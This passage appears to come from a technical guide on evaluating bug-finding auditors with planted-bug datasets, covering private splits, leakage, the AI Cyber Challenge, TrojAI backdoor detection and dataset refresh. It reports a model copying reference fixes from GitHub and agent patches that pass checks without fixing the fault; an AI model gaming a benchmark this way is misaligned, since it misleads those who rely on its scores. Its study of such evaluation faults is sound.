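This happened in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, reports that the organisers blocked internet access during the rounds, except to approved commercial language models and resources needed to build the software. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), about 94% of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Code with unpublished planted bugs would therefore have passed through those companies' servers. That mattered little because the final was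 held once, but the team in the running example wants to reuse its private bugs.

The provider could find the bugs without the answer key by comparing the buggy files with the public originals. The provider's records could also contain the auditor's findings.

A contract can require the provider to delete the requests and keep them out of training data, though the team can't easily verify that the provider has complied. If the developers supply the model's weights, the team can run everything on its own hardware, but companies that sell access to closed models rarely agree to this. The team could also limit what each provider sees by dividing its 100 private bugs into four groups of 25 and showing each provider only one group. This would make the recall estimates less precise. At a recall of 50%, the standard error would double from 5 percentage points to 10.

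### What private sets have revealed

The clearest evidence comes from TrojAI's February 2021 round, where Reese and colleagues compared scores on the three sets across a series of submissions. One team's second, third and fourth detectors did very well on the public models and poorly on both private sets. Its next detector did worse on the public models but better on the private ones, so choosing by public scores alone would have meant picking a detector that did worse on the private sets.

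Reese and colleagues examined the submission histories of three teams and found no sign that detectors did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout. Repeated scoring had apparently not led to much overfitting. The limit on submissions may have helped, but every team was under the same limit, so the comparison can't show whether it did.

Within a round, however, NIST built the test and holdout models in the same way, so the holdout could not reveal a detector that worked only on models built that way. Reese and colleagues therefore ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in their own round and poorly in the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors generalised better with each new round. Some of the poor results may be due to the scoring rule, which heavily penalised confident wrong answers,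 rather than to a failure to recognise the backdoors. Still, these results are a good reason for a holdout to use a different injector as well as different items.

The AI Cyber Challenge tested its finalists on new bugs. The scored round of the final, in August 2025, used 24 open-source repositories with 63 recorded vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers wrote most of these by hand, modelled on past flaws, to avoid contamination from training data. The seven finalists had practised in three unscored rounds with separate challenges. In the scored round, their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

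Many of the bugs were easy to find even though they were new. Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the winning team and the organisers, later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same vulnerabilities and found 34 of the 63. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 that the fuzzer had missed, so most of the systems could do more than standard fuzzing.

The final scores measure that ability poorly, though. Two strong systems nearly stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one very large project filled their disks, and another team lost most of its points for repairs because of a software error. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether a low score reflects weak technique, an outage or a choice of strategy. The practice rounds had no scores, so researchers also can't use the competition to measure a public–private gap.

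SWE-bench Pro, a collection of 1,865 repair tasks, has two private parts. One is a held-out set of 858 tasks, which mirrors the 731 public tasks but uses different repositories, to test for overfitting in future (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The other contains 276 tasks from startups' private code. According to Scale AI, which created the benchmark, the public tasks come from 11 repositories, the held-out tasks from 12 and the startup tasks from 18.

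The company publishes results for the startup tasks on its research site, Scale Labs, but says it will not post held-out results on its public leaderboards. Outsiders therefore can't use the held-out set, which best matches the public tasks, to check for overfitting.

Two other companies' websites report Scale's leaderboard results, including results for the startup tasks. Morph lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.9% on the public tasks, and Wombatech lists it at 47.1% on the startup tasks. If both figures are right, the gap is 4.8 points, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 12. This is very weak evidence of overfitting, because the two runs may have used different settings and startup code differs from open-source code in many ways.

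### What withholding leaves in place

Some faults inflate the public and private scores equally, so they don't show up in the gap between the two. If telltale comments raise recall from 40% to 58% on both splits, the gap is zero, but both scores are 18 percentage points too high.

Some bugs in the AI Cyber Challenge also carried signs that they were planted. Zhang and colleagues mention at least three planted backdoors that contained a "flag" string, a label familiar from hacking contests, and say that repairing them only required deleting the code. They don't measure whether the label also helped systems find the backdoors. But a label like this can reveal a planted bug even in code that nobody has seen before, as long as the auditor knows the convention.

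The contest's format also narrowed the search. *Direction for Detection* (2024) describes challenges in which the organisers planted vulnerabilities in the projects' commit histories and asked teams to identify the commits responsible. In the final, 30 of the 63 vulnerabilities were in a diff that the systems received, so the systems didn't have to search a whole repository for those, even though the bugs were new.

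Private models in TrojAI could be easier to classify if they were built from public ones. When NIST trained a model from scratch, its weights differed greatly from those of any other model. Training the largest models from scratch was too expensive, so NIST planted backdoors by further training a publicly available model. Reese and colleagues say this made detection significantly easier, because a detector could look for odd changes from the original. Similarly, an auditor that has memorised a public repository can look for a privately planted bug by comparing the code with the original.

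Withholding tasks drawn from public repositories doesn't hide their solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the public tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. SWE-bench Pro's held-out tasks also come from public repositories, so an agent with web access could look up those fixes too.

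These problems need the remedies from earlier sections, such as placebo edits, unpublished host code and a second injector.

### Faulty labels that outsiders can't check

Secrecy also makes mistakes in the answer key harder to find. Dan and colleagues checked all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, repaired 391 and discarded 89. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main fault was in the grading set-up or the software environment. In another 119, the tests required something the instructions didn't mention. One hidden test expected the application name "Sample", but following the instructions would have produced "Sample.app".

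The review took 23 engineers 404 hours. A second engineer checked each corrected instruction by solving the task without seeing the original version or the reference solution. Scale AI did part of this work itself, but outsiders had also found problems because the tasks were public. Users had reported that the containers exposed later fixes, and OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

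Nobody outside the company can check the 858 held-out tasks in this way. If they needed changes as often as the public ones, about 560 would have faults, though many might be minor.

Repairing only the public part can create a gap between the public and private scores that looks like overfitting. Suppose 10 of the 100 bugs in each part of the running example have no effect, and an auditor finds 60% of the real ones. It scores 54% on both parts. Users then identify the 10 faulty public items and the team removes them. The public score rises to 60% while the private score stays at 54%, a 6-point gap caused entirely by the repairs.

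Independent reviewers can check the private set under a confidentiality agreement. They would reproduce each bug's effect, look for real bugs in the clean twins, and publish the error rate without revealing the items. If a full check costs too much, they can check a random sample. Finding 3 faulty items out of 60 would give an estimated error rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1–14%. The reviewers should not be developing an auditor that will be scored on the set, and readers still have to trust the reviewers' judgement.

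The other answer is to publish the items once the team has stopped using them for scoring. To show that it hasn't changed them, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the whole private set at the start. The hash is a short code computed from the files, and changing any file would change it.

The AI Cyber Challenge is releasing its challenges and the finalists' systems as open source, although some material still awaits DARPA's approval. Zhang and colleagues have already used the challenges to examine the automated checks on repairs. They had two coding agents try to repair the 63 vulnerabilities, then reviewed by hand the patches that passed every check. They found that 20 of one agent's 53 passing patches and 26 of the other's 57 were wrong. Some stopped the program from crashing without fixing the underlying fault.

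Reviewing a private split only after it is retired is too late to help anyone who has already chosen an auditor by its private score. An independent review before scoring begins can prevent some bad choices, and releasing the split later lets everyone else check that review.

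## Refreshing and retiring a dataset

Even a private dataset eventually needs new items, because auditors improve until they find almost every bug, items leak, and developers learn how the injector tends to plant bugs. A refresh replaces old items with new ones, but it removes only the faults in the parts the team replaces.

### What a refresh can renew

The table lists five kinds of refresh, roughly from least to most effort. Each row applies when the team changes only that part and plants new bugs only where the change requires them.

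| What the team renews | Fault this reduces | Faults this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The wording and layout of the old files | Recall of the exact text | The same bugs in the same functions, which a model may still recognise |
| The bugs, in the old host code | Leaked answers, and tuning to particular bugs | Memory of the host code, and the injector's tells |
| The host code | Memory of the originals, and tuning to particular repositories | The injector's tells and favourite bugs |
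| The injector | The old injector's tells | Memory of the host code, the old list of bug types, and any tells of the new injector |
| The kinds of bug | The advantage of knowing which types to look for | Memory of the host code, and any tells that don't depend on the type |

Planting new bugs with the old injector only partly refreshes a dataset. No auditor has seen the new items, but they can contain the same artifacts as the old ones. If telltale comments raised an auditor's recall from 40% to 58% on the old set, the same kind of comment will raise it about as much on the new one. The team may then see similar scores and wrongly conclude that the old score was sound.

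An injector can also produce the same bug more than once. *SWE-at-Scale* reports a test of two injectors, a general language model told to modify the code and a model trained on reversed bug fixes. Each produced 200 candidate bugs per file. Of the usable bugs, 62% of the general model's were unique, compared with 88% of the trained model's. Both models produced a narrow range of bug types. Within a typical file, the general model's bugs were about as varied as 2.3 equally common types, and the trained model's as 4.2. A team could therefore plant thousands of distinct bugs and still test only a few kinds of mistake.

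New host code takes more work because someone has to get each repository running. *SWE-Hub* (2026), from Baidu's Qianfan Team, describes a pipeline that automates this setup. An agent packages each repository with the software it needs, and other components plant bugs and check them by running the tests. One of these components builds on SWE-smith's methods, so its edits could be familiar to an auditor trained on SWE-smith's public bugs, even though the code is new. Another plants faults that involve several modules, which changes the injector as well as the host code.

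### Rode0day's monthly bugs

The Rode0day competition gave bug-finding tools programs with newly injected bugs every month. Fasano (2019) reports in *Rode0day* that it began in May 2018, and that in the first year its organisers planted thousands of bugs in more than 50 programs and evaluated 35 bug-finders. Many of the programs reused the same host code. Bundt and colleagues count 55 buggy programs in the competition's archive, built from only 12 originals.

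Bundt and colleagues compared how long fuzzers took to find the bugs in Rode0day and LAVA-M to see whether Rode0day's were harder. They called a target program easy if its median discovery time was under five minutes and hard if it was longer.

| Programs | Median discovery time |
|---|---|
| LAVA-M, easy | about 60 seconds |
| Rode0day, easy | about 240 seconds |
| Rode0day, hard | about 3 hours |

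Even three hours is short for a fuzzing run, since runs in most of these experiments lasted at least 24 hours. Bundt and colleagues concluded that the new bugs were not substantially harder to find and advised against using either LAVA-M or the easy Rode0day programs to evaluate fuzzers.

The times can't show how much of the change came from the injector, because Rode0day also used different and often larger programs. In four of its programs, the bugs were about as easy to find as LAVA-M's. Two of those four contained the more complicated triggers described earlier, in 47 of their 151 bugs. All 56 bugs in the database SQLite had the old single-value trigger, yet the fuzzers found only 24 of them across all experiments. The host code apparently affected difficulty at least as much as the new trigger did.

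Monthly renewal kept participants from reusing old answers, but fuzzers could still reduce the new triggers to the old kind. A team that improves its injector should therefore check both whether the new bugs take longer to find and whether the old shortcut still works on them.

### Bugs that agents cause by accident

Sonwane and colleagues changed the injector more fundamentally in *BugPilot*. They asked an agent to add a feature to a repository without breaking anything, and kept the result if it made an existing test fail. The bugs were accidental, so the agent had no reason to disguise them with comments.

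The table compares these accidental bugs with bugs from three older sources. It shows the share that each model repaired, so a lower figure means harder bugs.

| Source of the bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| Reversed changes by human developers | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| Bugs an agent planted on purpose | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
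| Bugs an agent caused by accident | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

The accidental bugs were the hardest for two of the three models. The third, GPT-4o, did worse on the deliberate ones, although the paper describes the accidental bugs as hardest for all three.

Greater difficulty doesn't make these bugs more realistic. The changes that introduced them added a net 416 lines on average, compared with about 6 for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. An agent may fail simply because it has to search so much new code.

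*SWE-at-Scale* made a more controlled comparison of injectors, running every method on the same files, and the accidental bugs no longer stood out. When one model wrote the bugs for every method, three of the four repair models did better on the accidental bugs than on SWE-smith's rewritten functions. But the comparison is small. The published rates for accidental bugs are all multiples of 1/29, which suggests that the method produced only about 29 usable tasks, giving a standard error of about 9 points. The method also used 2.29 million tokens per task, more than 200 times as many as asking a model to modify the code directly.

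A test of auditors would have a further problem, because an accidental bug has no ready-made clean twin. The original repository lacks the whole feature, so an auditor could tell the two versions apart without noticing the bug. Someone would have to repair the feature, use the repaired version as the twin, and record which new lines caused the failure.

### A test that models solved at once

A dataset may also need refreshing before its first release. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, working from a list of 62 error types. The first version was useless because the errors were so basic that the models found them immediately. Litvak rebuilt the set over several rounds and found that making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, he removed a statistical transformation that the analysis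 needed.

On the final version, the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, including the removal of a paper's statement that it had reported every measure and exclusion.

Deleting code could be a useful way to plant bugs, because it adds no odd names or comments. In the running example, the injector could delete the line that removes duplicate rows before the data are split, so copies of the same row end up in both the training and test data. But a nearby comment could still mention the missing step, and if the host code is public, the original version would still reveal the deletion.

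The harder set also measures something slightly different from the first one. A reviewer that routinely asks for missing details will do well on deletions, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms. In its best run, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the 10 papers, and nobody checked how many were correct. Litvak also says he didn't verify all 100 errors by hand.

He published the papers, the errors and a log of how he made them. In his view, publishing the dataset "kills its utility" as a test, but someone else can easily repeat the exercise with 10 new papers. New papers would solve the problem of leaked answers, but developers who had studied the published error types and deletion method would still have an advantage, so a repeat should change those too.

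### Maintaining a benchmark near its ceiling

SWE-Bench Pro V2 contains real changes by developers rather than planted bugs, but its maintainers faced a similar problem. After the repairs described earlier, 642 tasks remained. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of them (99.4%) and that the weakest of the 11 systems they tested solved 87.2%.

Some of the increase over earlier scores came from the repairs. Of 27 instructions the engineers corrected, 18 belonged to tasks that every configuration tested on the old version had failed, so a higher score on V2 is not evidence that an agent has improved. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking web access doesn't stop a model from remembering public fixes, so some of the successes behind the 99.4% score may come from memory.

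To separate the systems better, the engineers selected 51 hard tasks, mostly by looking for ones that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on these ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solved 30. Even the hard tasks couldn't separate the top four systems. Selecting tasks that certain model families failed may also put those families at a disadvantage, as with filtered bugs. The engineers later edited 39 of the 51 instructions, so unclear instructions may have caused some of the original failures.

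Dan and colleagues argue that a benchmark near its ceiling is still useful for comparing cheaper models and for checking that a new version of an agent hasn't become worse. They also looked for faulty tasks by running four configurations of strong agents on every task and having a model judge whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This flagged 39 tasks that a review of the instructions, tests and solutions had missed.

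A planted-bug team could do the same by examining the bugs that every strong auditor misses and the clean twins that every strong auditor flags. The missed bugs may have no effect, and the flagged twins may contain real faults. A person should verify each case by running the code, because deleting every case the auditors get wrong would automatically raise their scores.

### Keeping old and new scores comparable

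After a refresh, a lower score may mean a weaker auditor or harder bugs. The team can tell which by running a reference auditor on both the old and new datasets. The reference auditor has to keep the same model, prompt and tools. Litvak notes that some providers update a model without changing its name, so a model that the team can store and run itself is safer.

Suppose the reference finds 60% of the old bugs and 45% of the new ones, and a new auditor finds 55% of the new ones. Adding the reference's 15-point drop would give the new auditor 70% on the old set. But the same rule would turn 90% into 105%, so the team should adjust in log-odds instead. The log-odds of a recall p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value.

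- The reference has log-odds of 0.41 on the old set and −0.20 on the new one, a difference of 0.61.
- The new auditor has log-odds of 0.20 on the new set.
- Adding the difference gives 0.20 + 0.61 = 0.81, which corresponds to a recall of about 69%.

The new auditor's 55% on the new set is therefore equivalent to about 69% on the old one. Under the same rule, a score of 90% on the new set would convert to about 94%.

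With 100 independent bugs in each set, the 95% interval for the 69% runs from about 53% to 82%. It is this wide because the calculation combines the sampling errors of three scores. The interval is narrower if both auditors tend to find the same new bugs, since chance in which bugs were sampled then affects both scores equally. The team should also compare false-alarm rates.

The method assumes that the new set is harder by the same amount for every auditor. This is most doubtful when the team has changed the injector or the kinds of bug. The team can check the assumption with a second reference. If that reference scores 50% on the old set and 48% on the new one, the new auditor's 55% converts to 57%. If the two conversions are as far apart as 57% and 69%, the team should measure both more precisely before using either, and publish no conversion if they still disagree.

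A contaminated reference is a more serious problem because it biases the result in one direction. Suppose the reference would have found 50% of the old bugs by skill, but leaked answers raised its score to 60%. The new set then looks harder than it is, and the new auditor's converted score is 69% instead of about 60%.

To avoid this, the team should choose a reference whose training ended before the old dataset became public. That rules out leaked answers but not memory of the host code, which may have been public for years. If only the old set's host code was public before the reference's training ended, memory of it would bias the conversion in the same direction. The safest comparison uses private bugs in unpublished code for both sets.

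### When to retire a dataset

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons to withdraw a benchmark, including scores near the ceiling, contamination and a high rate of faulty labels. It distinguishes full retirement from partial retirement, in which maintainers repair or replace some items. It doesn't set numerical thresholds, but it recommends planning for retirement when creating the benchmark. Setting thresholds in that plan would also help, because developers whose systems do well have little reason to retire a benchmark later. Four signs are particularly relevant to planted bugs.

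Scores near the ceiling leave little room to rank the best auditors. At 97% recall on 100 bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 92% to 99%. The team can keep the set for weaker auditors and for checking new versions. The real ceiling may also be below 100%. If 5 of the 100 bugs have no effect, an auditor that understands the code should find at most about 95%, and a score of 99% would suggest that it is using a leak or a tell.

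The team should stop using the public part of the dataset for scoring once the gap between public and private scores has grown by more than chance would explain. If the items stay the same, a fixed difference in difficulty can't explain a gap that grows from 3 points to 17 as developers release new auditors.

Suppose auditors used to flag 12% of placebo files, which contain only harmless edits made by the injector, and now flag 30%, while their rate on untouched files has stayed at 10%. With 100 placebo files, chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point rise. The auditors have probably become more sensitive to the injector's marks. The team should therefore retire the injector along with its bugs, because new bugs from the same injector would carry the same marks.

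If the answer key becomes public, the team should immediately stop using the exposed bugs to score any auditor that could have seen them through training or web access. Scores from before the leak remain valid, and the team can still test an older model if it has no network access. If 20 out of 100 bugs leak, the other 80 may still be usable, but the leak shows developers how the injector works, so the team should run the placebo test again before relying on the remaining bugs.

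San Joaquin and colleagues recommend publishing a notice wherever the benchmark first appeared, giving the affected version, the reason, any replacement and advice on interpreting past results. The maintainers of a planted-bug dataset can also release each auditor's result on every bug. If someone later finds that 10 of the bugs had no effect, readers can recalculate the old scores without them.
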